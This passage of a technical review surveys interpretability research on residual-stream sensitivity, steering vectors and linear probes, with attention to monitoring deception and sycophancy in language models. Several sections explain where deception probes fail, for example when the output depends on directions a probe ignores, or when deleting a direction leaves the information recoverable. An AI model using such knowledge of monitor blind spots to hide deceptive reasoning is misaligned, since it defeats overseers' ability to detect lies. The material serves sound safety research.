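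OLMo's developers published its weights from before training, so the trained model can be compared with the same architecture at random weights. Training lowers the product's effective rank from about 326 to about 42. The real fall is probably larger than eightfold, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values of each product to save computation. No effective rank could therefore exceed 512, and the untrained figure is fairly close to that limit. The same limit applies to the effective rank of 436 for Llama's last layer.

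In this narrowing, different changes to one token's vector have similar effects, whereas in rank collapse the vectors of different tokens become alike. Training keeps token vectors varied, as Song and colleagues' measurements showed, but it makes the effects of different changes more alike.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. It rewrites a model's computation for one input as an almost exactly linear map and finds that very few directions dominate. Many of the strongest directions correspond to concepts related to the most likely next token. A feature such as a hidden goal may have little to do with the next token, so it could easily fall outside the dominant directions.

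### Non-normality

Fernando and Guitchounts trace the narrowing to a property called non-normality. A matrix is normal if its eigenvectors, the directions it maps onto multiples of themselves, are at right angles to each other. Its eigenvalues then reveal how much it stretches any vector. For a non-normal matrix they can mislead badly. Take

(x, y) → (x + 5y, y).

A change in y comes out 5.1 times as long because it also feeds into x, even though both eigenvalues are 1. The singular values are 5.19 and 0.19, so the effective rank is 1.01. Without the 5, the matrix would be the identity, with an effective rank of 2.

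The same surgery works on a real layer. The Schur decomposition writes any Jacobian as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*,

where Q is a rotation (with complex numbers), Λ holds the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and N has entries only above the diagonal, like the 5 in the example. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied N by a factor c in every layer and recomputed the effective rank over the whole depth. The baselines differ slightly from the figures above.

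| Model | N removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | N doubled (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

In the untrained OLMo, changing c made almost no difference. The structure of N matters as well as its size. Replacing N with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. When N was kept but each layer was given a random rotation Q, the effective rank stayed low in Llama, at 16.5, but rose to 305 in OLMo. In OLMo, the narrowing therefore also depends on how the layers are oriented relative to one another.

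Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that removing non-normality largely eliminates the bottleneck. This fits OLMo, which returns almost to its untrained level. But the resulting 45 directions in Llama and 39 in Gemma are still less than 2% of the total, so the eigenvalues must account for much of the narrowing in those models.

Non-normality declines with depth. The layers' own computations remain non-normal throughout, but in late layers they are small compared with the identity matrix. This agrees with the earlier finding that late layers change the stream less.

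It is less clear how the layers combine to produce the narrowing. In Llama, one layer's strongest output directions overlap with the next layer's most sensitive input directions only as much as chance would predict. But *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) left out the skip connections and found that the strongest directions of different layers align in 38 trained models, but not before training. Both findings can be true if many layers are sensitive to the same input directions and all write to a different, shared set of output directions.

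### Sensitivity is not stored information

The measurement isn't enough to support Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that the bottleneck limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output. In the example with stretch factors of 1.2 and 1, the effective rank is 1.00, but both directions reach the output without shrinking, and a probe could read both. Even a direction that shrinks tenfold stays just as readable if the noise along it also shrinks tenfold. Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the models in which Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same final vector.

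The averaging adds another uncertainty. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average Jacobian can have very different singular values from the Jacobians that go into it. Suppose the Jacobian for one input stretches two directions by 10 and 1, and the Jacobian for another input stretches them by 1 and 10. Each has an effective rank of 1.06, but their average stretches both directions by 5.5 and has an effective rank of 2.

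Averaging can also hide an effect. Ostrow and colleagues construct a case in which one direction has the same effect in every context, while a second direction's effect reverses from one context to the next. The second direction's effects cancel out in the average, even though it has an effect in each context. A feature such as "the honest answer is embarrassing" might do this, pushing the model towards "yes" after one question and towards "no" after another.

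Fernando and Guitchounts also ran each layer on one token at a time, with no other tokens to attend to, so their Jacobians leave out any effect of a change on later tokens. If the model encodes information about a lie at one token and attention carries it to later tokens, the effective rank doesn't reflect that influence.

Ostrow and colleagues did include later tokens, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. They proved that the directions an average Jacobian weights most heavily can account for almost none or almost all of the variation in the activations. In the models they tested, the directions of greatest variation affected the final layer much more than random ones. So a feature that varies a lot is more likely, but not guaranteed, to have an effect.

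### Small changes and large ones

A Jacobian describes only very small changes, and trained models respond unusually weakly to them. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activations after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The output hardly changed within certain regions, then changed sharply at their boundaries. Untrained models didn't have these regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), this resistance to change depends on the direction of the change and grows with the number of layers between the change and the measurement. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes the regions as basins specific to a feature, and finds that steering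 moves activations from one basin to another.

A feature can therefore look inert in a Jacobian and still decide the answer. Suppose a feature x is 0 for honest inputs and 1 for deceptive ones, and the probability of a false answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))).

At x = 0, the slope is about 0.0009, so the Jacobian suggests that x hardly matters. But changing x from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.00005 to 0.99995. A safer way to test a safety-relevant feature is to change it by as much as it varies in practice.

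### Writing a direction and looking for it at the end

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) tested larger changes in a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 Small architecture. Before a chosen layer, Oskin added a vector w, with a tenth of the stream's typical norm, to the stream at 10% of token positions and recorded the resulting change Δ in the final stream. Survival is the cosine similarity between Δ and w. Spill is the typical size of the change at positions where Oskin did not add w, divided by its typical size at positions where Oskin did.

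There were four kinds of direction:

- random directions
- the average state that a particular token produces at that layer
- directions along which the stream varies most, excluding those the unembedding reads most strongly
- the unembedding direction of a particular word, which raises that word's score directly

Depth mattered far more than the kind of direction. Survival was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 and 0.33 to 0.81 for vectors added before layer 11. Spill fell from 0.40 at layer 0 to 0.04 at layer 11, so changes made in late layers mostly stay on their own token.

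The written vector w may still be present when survival is low. If the skip connections carry w to the end intact, a cosine of 0.11 means the total change is about nine times as long as w. The rest of the change is the model's response to w, which lies in other directions. A probe along w might still detect w, and a retrained probe could also use the response. A later layer may instead have erased w and left only the response, and the cosine can't distinguish these cases.

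Random directions survived best at every depth. Oskin's explanation is that the skip connections preserve everything by default, so a direction that survives less well is one the model has acted on. The directions along which the stream varies most were the most altered at nearly every depth. For monitoring, this means a long-lived direction isn't necessarily important, since it may last because no later layer uses it.

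In another experiment, Oskin tested this directly by writing a direction at layer 8 and installing an artificial neuron at layer 10 that responds to it by promoting an unrelated word. With a random direction or any of the others, the written vector alone promoted the word by a factor of only 1.1, and the neuron alone had no effect. Together they promoted it by a factor of 3.5. The same vector in the stream can therefore have little effect or a large one, depending on whether a later component reads it.

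Some of the model's own neurons are just as easy to activate. Oskin took the direction that one layer-10 neuron responds to and added it to the stream at layer 8, which moved the word "around" from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among the possible next tokens. Disabling that neuron removed about 90% of the effect, and the average reduction across twelve neurons was 86%. A monitor would miss such a pathway unless its probe overlapped with that direction.

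### Image tokens after the model has used them

In vision-language models, information about an image can stay readable after the output stops depending on it. These models turn an image into vectors and process them alongside the text tokens. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set all image-token vectors in LLaVA-NeXT 7B to zero at a chosen layer and let the model continue. This ruined the model's descriptions when done in early layers, but had almost no effect on their coherence after layer 12 of 32. Linear probes on the image tokens at layers throughout the model could still identify what the image showed about as well as classifiers built on dedicated vision models.

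Coherence is a weak test, though, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also pass. *HiDrop* (2026) measured task performance in the related LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Discarding the image tokens in the early or middle layers caused a severe drop, and they were no longer needed only after about layer 24.

The cut-off also depends on what the model has to write. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, removed image tokens after different layers in three families of models. Single-token answers held up fairly well under early removal, but captions approached their normal quality only if the image tokens remained until late in the stack. In a long caption, the model has to use the image again for each new detail. By analogy, a monitor's designers can't assume that a feature that stops affecting a one-word answer after some layer also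 stops affecting a longer response.

The image still matters after the cut-off, but the original copy of its information doesn't, because attention has already copied what the model needs to the text tokens. Csordás and colleagues found something similar in text, where skipping late layers on earlier tokens hardly affected later tokens. A monitor can still use an old copy to detect what the model had encoded at that point, but the copy won't reflect a change of plan later in the text.

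### When the probe and the output depend on different directions

Even at one layer and one token, a probe may use directions that the output doesn't depend on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely their directions match the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

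They then removed three equally large sets of features and counted how often the answer changed.

| Test | Features in both rankings | Features only the probe weights heavily | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 16 features | 13% | 6% | 1% |
| Average of five runs, 23 features | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1% |
| Separate test data, 28 features | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1% |

With 54 shared features, the proportion of answers that changed rose to 27%. In the main test, features weighted heavily only by the probe had a smaller effect on the answer than the shared features, but shifted the probe's score about five times as much.

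The gap also appears on separate data, but it is smaller. Part of it arises because a feature can point along the probe's direction but rarely be active, in which case removing it changes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for the features' activity, removing the 16 that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6% of answers. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which features the model uses, but the information this probe picked up was at least partly related to the answer.

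The gap between what can be read from the stream and what influences the output also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that encode which category a word belongs to. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the directions both predicted the category and influenced the model's word choice. In Qwen3 14B, they often predicted the category reasonably well but had little influence on word choice.

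The two kinds of mismatch affect a monitor differently. Suppose an early layer writes "this answer is false" to two entries of the stream, and later layers use only the second. A probe on the first entry detects lies as long as the entries agree, even though changing that entry wouldn't affect the answer. But if an unusual prompt activates only the second entry, the probe misses the lie. A test set of ordinary lies wouldn't reveal this failure, because the entries agree on all of them.

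Designers can look for such pathways before they deploy a monitor. One backward pass shows how sensitive a chosen output, such as the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", is to every direction at every layer. A direction that strongly affects the answer but has no weight in the probe deserves a closer look. Because models are robust to small changes, the next step is to replace the feature's value in a deceptive example with its value in an honest one and see whether the answer changes.

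## Where steering works, and where it differs from reading

The best layer for reading a feature is often a poor layer for steering it, because a probe only has to find the feature in the residual stream, while a steering vector has to change what the remaining layers do.

### Early and late additions

Suppose a researcher adds αv to the stream at layer l. The recursion in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the final stream into three parts:

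final stream = h(l) + αv + R(α),

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later blocks write when they process the altered stream. The skip connections carry αv forward from any layer, so the choice of layer mainly determines what R(α) can contribute.

If v is added after the last layer, it can only raise or lower the scores of particular words, because no blocks remain to process it. A vector added early passes through many blocks, which can turn it into a different plan for the whole answer. But they can also cancel it or turn it into something unintended, and the model may not yet have computed the feature that v is supposed to change. A vector added in a late layer may come after the model has determined its answer. It may also affect only the token where it is added, since Csordás and colleagues found that late-layer computation on one token in Llama 3.1 70B hardly affects later tokens.

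Researchers often compromise by steering in the middle of the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes steering at layer 40, within the range where a probe was accurate, so that half the network could still process the vector.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B was much better at locating a concept vector added at an early layer. The researchers added the vector to one of ten sentences in a prompt, then asked the model which sentence contained the "injected thought". The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time when they added the vector at layer 2, compared with 10% by chance, but its accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8. They argue that the model needs enough remaining layers to carry the vector's effect to the answer before later layers dampen it. However, a vector of a given strength had the same length at every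 layer, while the residual stream usually grows with depth, so late additions were probably also weaker relative to the stream.

Later layers can also amplify a steering vector's effect. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), learned steering vectors turned the last token's vector by about 12 degrees at the steered layer and by more than 40 degrees at the final layer. This increase could come from R(α) rather than from growth in v itself, which would fit Oskin's finding that most of the final change points away from the direction originally written.

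### Training a separate vector for each layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector added at an early layer works by turning into the vector one would have added at a later layer. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for one layer at a time, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Vectors at most layers raised the average score on six maths benchmarks, both in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B.

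For each vector, they computed the shift it caused in every token at each later layer, then took the cosine between each shift and the average shift at that layer. In Qwen, the cosine was at least 0.8 one layer after the addition, so nearly all tokens moved the same way. It declined with distance but stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the last layer. The effect therefore stays fairly consistent across tokens, but these cosines compare shifts only within a layer, so they don't measure whether its direction stays fixed from layer to layer.

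The shifts were nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at the later layers. Orthogonal vectors can still have the same effect on behaviour, so Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the originals. Neither matched the original's performance. Steering therefore seems to use different mechanisms at different layers, and a vector found at layer 10 may not be an early form of the right vector for layer 20.

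The effects did converge by the end. In Qwen, vectors from any two layers before the last caused average shifts in the final stream whose cosine similarity was at least 0.75. This is roughly what to expect if a few directions dominate the final response to a change, as Fernando and Guitchounts's Jacobians suggest.

The last layer's vector was the exception, with a cosine of about 0.21 to the others. It mainly made answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. In a safety test, a last-layer vector that promotes "Sorry" could similarly raise the refusal rate without changing how the model assesses the request.

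### Predicting where a vector will work

Trying every layer is slow, so Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed the Linear Accessibility Profile, which estimates the best layer in advance. It works as follows:

1. Collect prompts with a single-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of".
2. At every layer, apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the last token's vector, as if the model ended there. Researchers call this the logit lens.
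3. Count how often the correct answer gets the highest score. This share is A_lin.
4. Train a small neural network to adjust the vector before the unembedding, and count again. The increase is the probe gap, which indicates information that is present but not in the form the unembedding uses.
5. Add small random vectors and measure how strongly the final scores react. A strong reaction marks a layer where steering is likely to be unpredictable.

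To test the prediction, Billa computed a difference-of-means direction between prompts with a chosen answer and the other prompts. Adding this direction to the model's activations on the other prompts should make the chosen answer more likely. Billa tested 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers such as "Europe" and "Asia", in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation between a family's highest A_lin and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Within a family, the correlation between A_lin and the steering effect across layers was between 0.63 and 0.92.

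Billa tried to replace London with Paris in two models, and steering at the middle layer failed in both. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", while steering at layer 13 left its text unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering worked at layer 13 of 16 but had no effect at layer 8.

Part of the correlation is trivial, because families with an A_lin near zero also have almost no steering effect. Without families whose peak was 0.1 or lower, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three. Depth explains another part, since A_lin and the steering effect both rise towards the end of the model. After Billa controlled for layer number in Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.51.

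The two quantities are also closely related by design. A_lin measures whether the unembedding can already decode a word from the residual stream, and the steering test measures whether adding a vector makes that word more likely. A late-layer vector that points toward "Paris" does well on this test, much as Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector promoted "To". Deception doesn't correspond to a single word, so the profile may not apply to it.

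Results on broader behaviours support that distinction. In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered the chat version of Gemma-2-2B towards safety, fairness and truthfulness, and found that the middle layers were the most effective and stable. In Billa's refusal experiment on a 16-layer Llama model, steering worked well from layer 8 onwards. A late layer is therefore a reasonable first guess for changing one word of an answer, and a middle layer for changing a behaviour.

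A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to which layer to steer. Logistic regression had over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering in early layers had no effect. For prompts that continue a sequence, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best steering layer. But 93% accuracy is not impressive if the probe's task was to separate prompts with the target answer from the rest. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer "November", so a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 98% of the time.

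*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) proposes choosing where to steer by taking the difference in activations for each pair of contrasting prompts and measuring how well these differences align with each other. This method doesn't depend on the unembedding. Steering was more likely to work well at layers with high alignment, and the best region varied strongly between concepts.

### The best layer also depends on the input

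Even for one behaviour, different prompts may need steering at different layers. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives the example of steering a model towards positive reviews. A positive film review might mention the acting, while a positive restaurant review might mention the flavour, and the model may represent these concepts at different depths.

They tested this on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality traits and AI risks. For each question, they steered the model at several strengths and fitted a line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the target answer. The slope of the line is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means steering pushes the model away from that answer.

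| Model | Average distance of a question's best layer from the fixed layer | Possible gain in steerability | Gain with predicted layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) | 3.8 layers | 55% | 19% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers) | 6.5 layers | 86% | 12% |

Achieving the possible gain requires knowing the best layer for each question in advance. The last column shows results when a small network predicts the layer from an embedding of the prompt, and most of the possible gain has yet to be achieved this way. Still, in the Llama model, steering worked in the intended direction for 85% of questions with predicted layers, compared with 75% with a fixed layer.

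Gadgil and colleagues also tested steering on open-ended answers. On a safety dataset, steering the Llama model at a fixed layer gave a mean steerability slightly below zero, and steering at predicted layers raised it to 0.86. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea by also choosing how many layers to steer for each prompt, from zero to five.

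An average over many prompts can therefore hide a minority on which a steering vector has the opposite of the intended effect. Anyone who steers a model for safety should check how many prompts are in this minority, as well as the mean effect.

### Reading late and steering early in Llama 3.1 8B

Bajwa and Poesio, in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose the layers for reading and steering separately within one model. They studied three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

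- For deception, the model's turn began a true fact after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They cut off the last five words, so either version could still end in a lie.
- For high stakes, they used McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic user requests.
- For sycophancy, a professor stated a belief, and the reply either agreed with a false claim or told the truth. In 29% of the truthful examples the professor was right, so agreement alone didn't reveal sycophancy.

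They chose the detection layer by the cross-validated AUROC of a difference-of-means probe. For steering, they chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect and gave each layer its own vector. The table also gives the best probe's AUROC on data unlike the training data and the type of direction that steered best.

| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers | Best probe on new data | Best steering direction |
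|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 | Logistic regression, all tokens (0.72) | Difference of means |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 | Logistic regression, all tokens (0.77) | Difference of means |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 | Difference of means, last token (0.88) | Logistic regression with learned token weights |

For high stakes and sycophancy, the detection layer comes about ten layers after the steering block ends. For deception, the detection layer falls within the steering block, but that choice of layer is close to arbitrary because the AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20.

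Bajwa and Poesio measured steering by the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which they adapted from earlier work on truthfulness. The model reads a transcript and answers whether, for example, the assistant in it was deceptive. Let D be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". Then

NIE = (D_steered − D_off) / (D_on − D_off),

where D_off is the average for transcripts without the behaviour, D_on for transcripts with it, and D_steered for transcripts without it after steering. If D_off is −0.6, D_on is 0.2 and steering raises D to −0.2, the NIE is 0.5, so steering has moved the model's judgment halfway. They scaled every vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation from one class to the other.

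The NIE can mislead in at least two ways. If the model hardly distinguishes the two classes, the denominator is close to zero and small changes produce large values. Steering may also make the model say "yes" to any question. Hahami and colleagues found in the same model that steering raised the score for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount whether they asked if it had noticed an injected vector or if humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

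Bajwa and Poesio's method of measuring the NIE may also favour early layers. They steered only the transcript, while the model answers at a later token, so attention has to carry the change there. If attention in late layers carries little information between tokens, as in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a vector applied at a late layer would score badly even if it could change the model's own writing.

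To test how steering affected the model's own writing, they steered the prompt and every generated token, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the behaviour from 1 to 10. The ratings often did not match the NIE. On real conversations unlike the training data, the difference-of-means vector for high stakes reached an NIE of 1.34 at a coefficient of 2, more than the full gap between the classes, but the rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For deception, ratings on new data changed by at most 1.4 points at any steering strength.

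For sycophancy, the NIE and the rating disagreed in the opposite direction. On maths questions, the difference-of-means vector at a coefficient of 1 lowered the NIE to −0.92 but raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42. Coherence also fell to 4.17, so some of the increase may come from damaged text. These generations used the layers with the highest NIE, and selecting layers by generated text might have led to different ones.

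Logistic regression was the best detector overall, but its direction for deception sometimes steered the model the wrong way. On one set of new scenarios, its NIE fell steadily from 0.087 at a coefficient of −2 to −0.087 at 2.

Bajwa and Poesio list several limits. They didn't validate the ratings against human judgments, and each rating averages only 24 answers. They chose both sets of layers using difference-of-means directions, which may favour that method. They never steered with last-token directions, even though one of these was the best sycophancy detector. The reversal for sycophancy may therefore partly reflect the directions they had available. They didn't test whether the sycophancy probes distinguish sycophancy from honest agreement. They only tested steering to induce a behaviour in examples that lacked it, whereas a safety team would usually want to suppress one.

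### Why a good detector can be a poor handle

A direction is a causal handle on a behaviour if changing the residual stream along it changes the behaviour as intended. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of a detector that isn't a causal handle. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places and people, including one about the capital of the invented "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000. But adding the difference-of-means direction made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

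They built another detection direction from the unembedding weights of cautious and confident opening words, and a refusal direction from words such as "cannot". This detection direction was nearly orthogonal to both the refusal direction (cosine 0.12) and the earlier detection direction (cosine 0.11), although both detection directions separated real from invented names almost perfectly. Finding one detector therefore does little to identify the direction the model acts on.

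Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between a detector and a known control direction doesn't predict whether the detector can steer. When they built the directions independently, the cosine was close to chance both for behaviours that were easy to steer and for those that weren't.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small steering vector into three factors. Let r be 1 for every word that expresses a concept and 0 for all other words, and let Jv be the change in the model's word scores when v is added. The change in the concept's total probability is then approximately

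σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv),

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is how much v changes the scores at all. The second, responsiveness, is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. The third, alignment, is whether v favours the concept's words over others.

Responsiveness, σ(r) = √(q(1 − q)), depends only on the concept's current probability q. Responsiveness is 0.5 when q = 0.5 and 0.01 when q = 0.0001, so with the other factors equal, the same push has a fiftieth of the effect in the second case. A vector may fail on one prompt and work on another simply because the second prompt already makes the concept plausible.

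Across four models and 50 concepts, steering was 84% weaker when capacity was low and 95% weaker when responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect of steering. The best direction for a concept also varied between contexts, with cosine similarities mostly below 0.2, which helps explain why a single fixed vector is unreliable.

The output was sensitive to only about 8 to 13 effective directions in early layers, compared with 37 to 97 in late ones. A steering vector added early has more layers to act through, but it is more likely to miss the few directions that affect the output.

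Difference-of-means directions had 26% more capacity than trained probes, which may be why they steered better in two of Bajwa and Poesio's three cases. Shafran and Geva then restricted probes to the 128 directions with the highest capacity. This improved median steering scores by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often steered about as well as difference-of-means directions, so most of the gain came from closing the gap between the two methods.

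The same mismatch appears in other settings. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which examined medical errors, a probe's confidence in a case did not correlate with the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002). *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features steer well if they reliably change the words the model produces, but poorly if they only respond to the right words in the input.

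### Detect, steer and remove

Three tests together give a better check on whether a direction is a causal handle. The detection test measures the direction's AUROC on new data. The steering test adds it at increasing strengths and checks whether the behaviour changes steadily in the intended direction. The removal test deletes the stream's component along the unit vector v,

h → h − (h·v)v,

and checks whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

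Successful steering shows that pushing along v is enough to produce the behaviour, though the model may normally produce it in some other way. Successful removal shows that the model's normal computation depends on v. A direction that fails both tests can still be used for monitoring if it is a reliable detector, but it must pass the removal test if the goal is to suppress deception by deleting it.

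Both interventions need controls, because almost any large change to the stream can disturb a model. Galeone and colleagues compared their steering directions with 100 random ones of the same length. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests a direction linked to models giving in under pressure by deleting it at several points in every layer, so that no later block can write it back. As a control, it also deletes a direction that had failed an earlier validation step. If that changed the behaviour too, the deletion would be causing general damage instead of removing a specific mechanism.

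An intervention can also change the output in an unintended way. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that their truth probe shared with the model's decision, nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

The more serious problem is that deleting one direction may not remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) deleted a probe's direction and then trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. The model may likewise keep using a second copy of the information, so unchanged behaviour after the deletion doesn't show that the feature is unused.

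Jiang therefore kept deleting directions until either no linear probe could beat chance or the process reached a fixed limit, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. The small models had learned tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. On two of the three tasks, deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced performance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, compared with less than 4% for random directions.

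In a 12-layer Pythia model that Jiang fine-tuned to track nested brackets, deleting a single direction did the most damage at layer 7, while the probe worked best later, at layer 11. This resembles the order that Bajwa and Poesio found for high stakes and sycophancy, although single-direction deletion measures how fragile the computation is, not where it takes place.

Deception may be especially hard to test this way, since Boxo and colleagues had to delete many directions before probes could no longer detect it. If deleting one deception direction had no effect, that would mean little unless a new probe also failed to detect deception. Complete deletion gets harder as models get wider. In Jiang's pretrained models, which have 768-entry vectors, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before the limit of 256 deleted directions.

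## How architecture and training decide whether any layer keeps the signal

Choosing which layer to probe only helps if at least one layer holds a readable signal. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested whether a probe could read signs that a model's next-word prediction was about to be wrong. In some models, the probe could barely read these signs at any layer, and at least one of these models had held the signal early in training and lost it later.

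### What a probe adds to the model's own confidence

A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probe can predict this loss just by detecting how unsure the model is, but the output probabilities already show that. Carmichael therefore defines observability as how well a linear probe predicts the loss after controlling for the model's confidence and the norm of the token's vector at that layer. Confidence here means the highest probability the model gives to any next token.

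The measurement works as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from confidence and norm, using text from Wikipedia.
2. Label each token 1 if its loss is higher than the regression predicts, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a linear probe on the layer's vectors to predict these labels.
4. On fresh text, rank the tokens by probe score, loss, confidence and norm. Remove whatever the last two rankings explain from the first two, and correlate what remains.

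The result is a partial correlation, ρ. With a single control, it has a simple formula:

ρ = (r_sl − r_sc · r_lc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_lc²)),

where s is the probe's score, l the loss, c the model's lack of confidence, and each r the ordinary correlation between two of them. Suppose r_sl is 0.51 and r_lc is 0.6. If r_sc is 0.5, ρ is 0.30, so the probe adds something to confidence. If r_sc is 0.85, ρ is 0, because the probe predicts the loss only to the extent that it detects low confidence. The raw correlation with the loss is 0.51 in both cases.

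In the smallest GPT-2 model, the raw correlation was 0.514 and ρ was 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, with a range of 44% to 76%. The output still accounted for some of the remaining correlation in GPT-2, where ρ fell to 0.211 when Carmichael also controlled for how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

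Carmichael's stricter measure also controls for the output of a small neural network that predicts the loss from the final layer. In GPT-2, a signal of 0.140 remained at layer 8 of 12. A probe in the middle of the model therefore picked up information that neither the model's confidence nor this predictor captured.

### A signal that forms early and then disappears

The Pythia suite has models of eight sizes, all trained on the same data with the same tokenizer and type of optimiser, so it is a better test of architecture than a collection of unrelated models. The table gives observability at the best layer and what remains of it under the stricter control. It includes a second version of the 1.4B model, trained on the same data with duplicates removed.

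| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Observability | With the stricter control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

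The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads all end up near 0.10, which Carmichael calls observability collapse. The other six range from 0.21 to 0.38. In the collapsed models, the signal is about equally weak at every layer, so monitoring a different layer wouldn't help.

Small neural probes didn't recover much either. On separate test text, they raised the score from 0.126 to 0.139 in the 410M model and from 0.129 to 0.172 in the 1.4B model. The 1.4B score nearly matches the 0.174 that a linear probe reached on the same kind of test in Gemma 3 1B, which Carmichael doesn't count as collapsed. The two groups are therefore less sharply separated outside the Pythia suite than within it.

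Carmichael then measured ten saved training states of the 1B and 1.4B models, whose vectors have the same length. At step 256, observability was 0.315 in the 1B model and 0.297 in the 1.4B model. The 1.4B model reached 0.314 by step 1,000. Around step 16,000, both models fell below 0.15, which Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. The 1B model recovered by step 32,000 and finished at 0.246, while the 1.4B model recovered only briefly, at step 64,000, and finished at 0.106.

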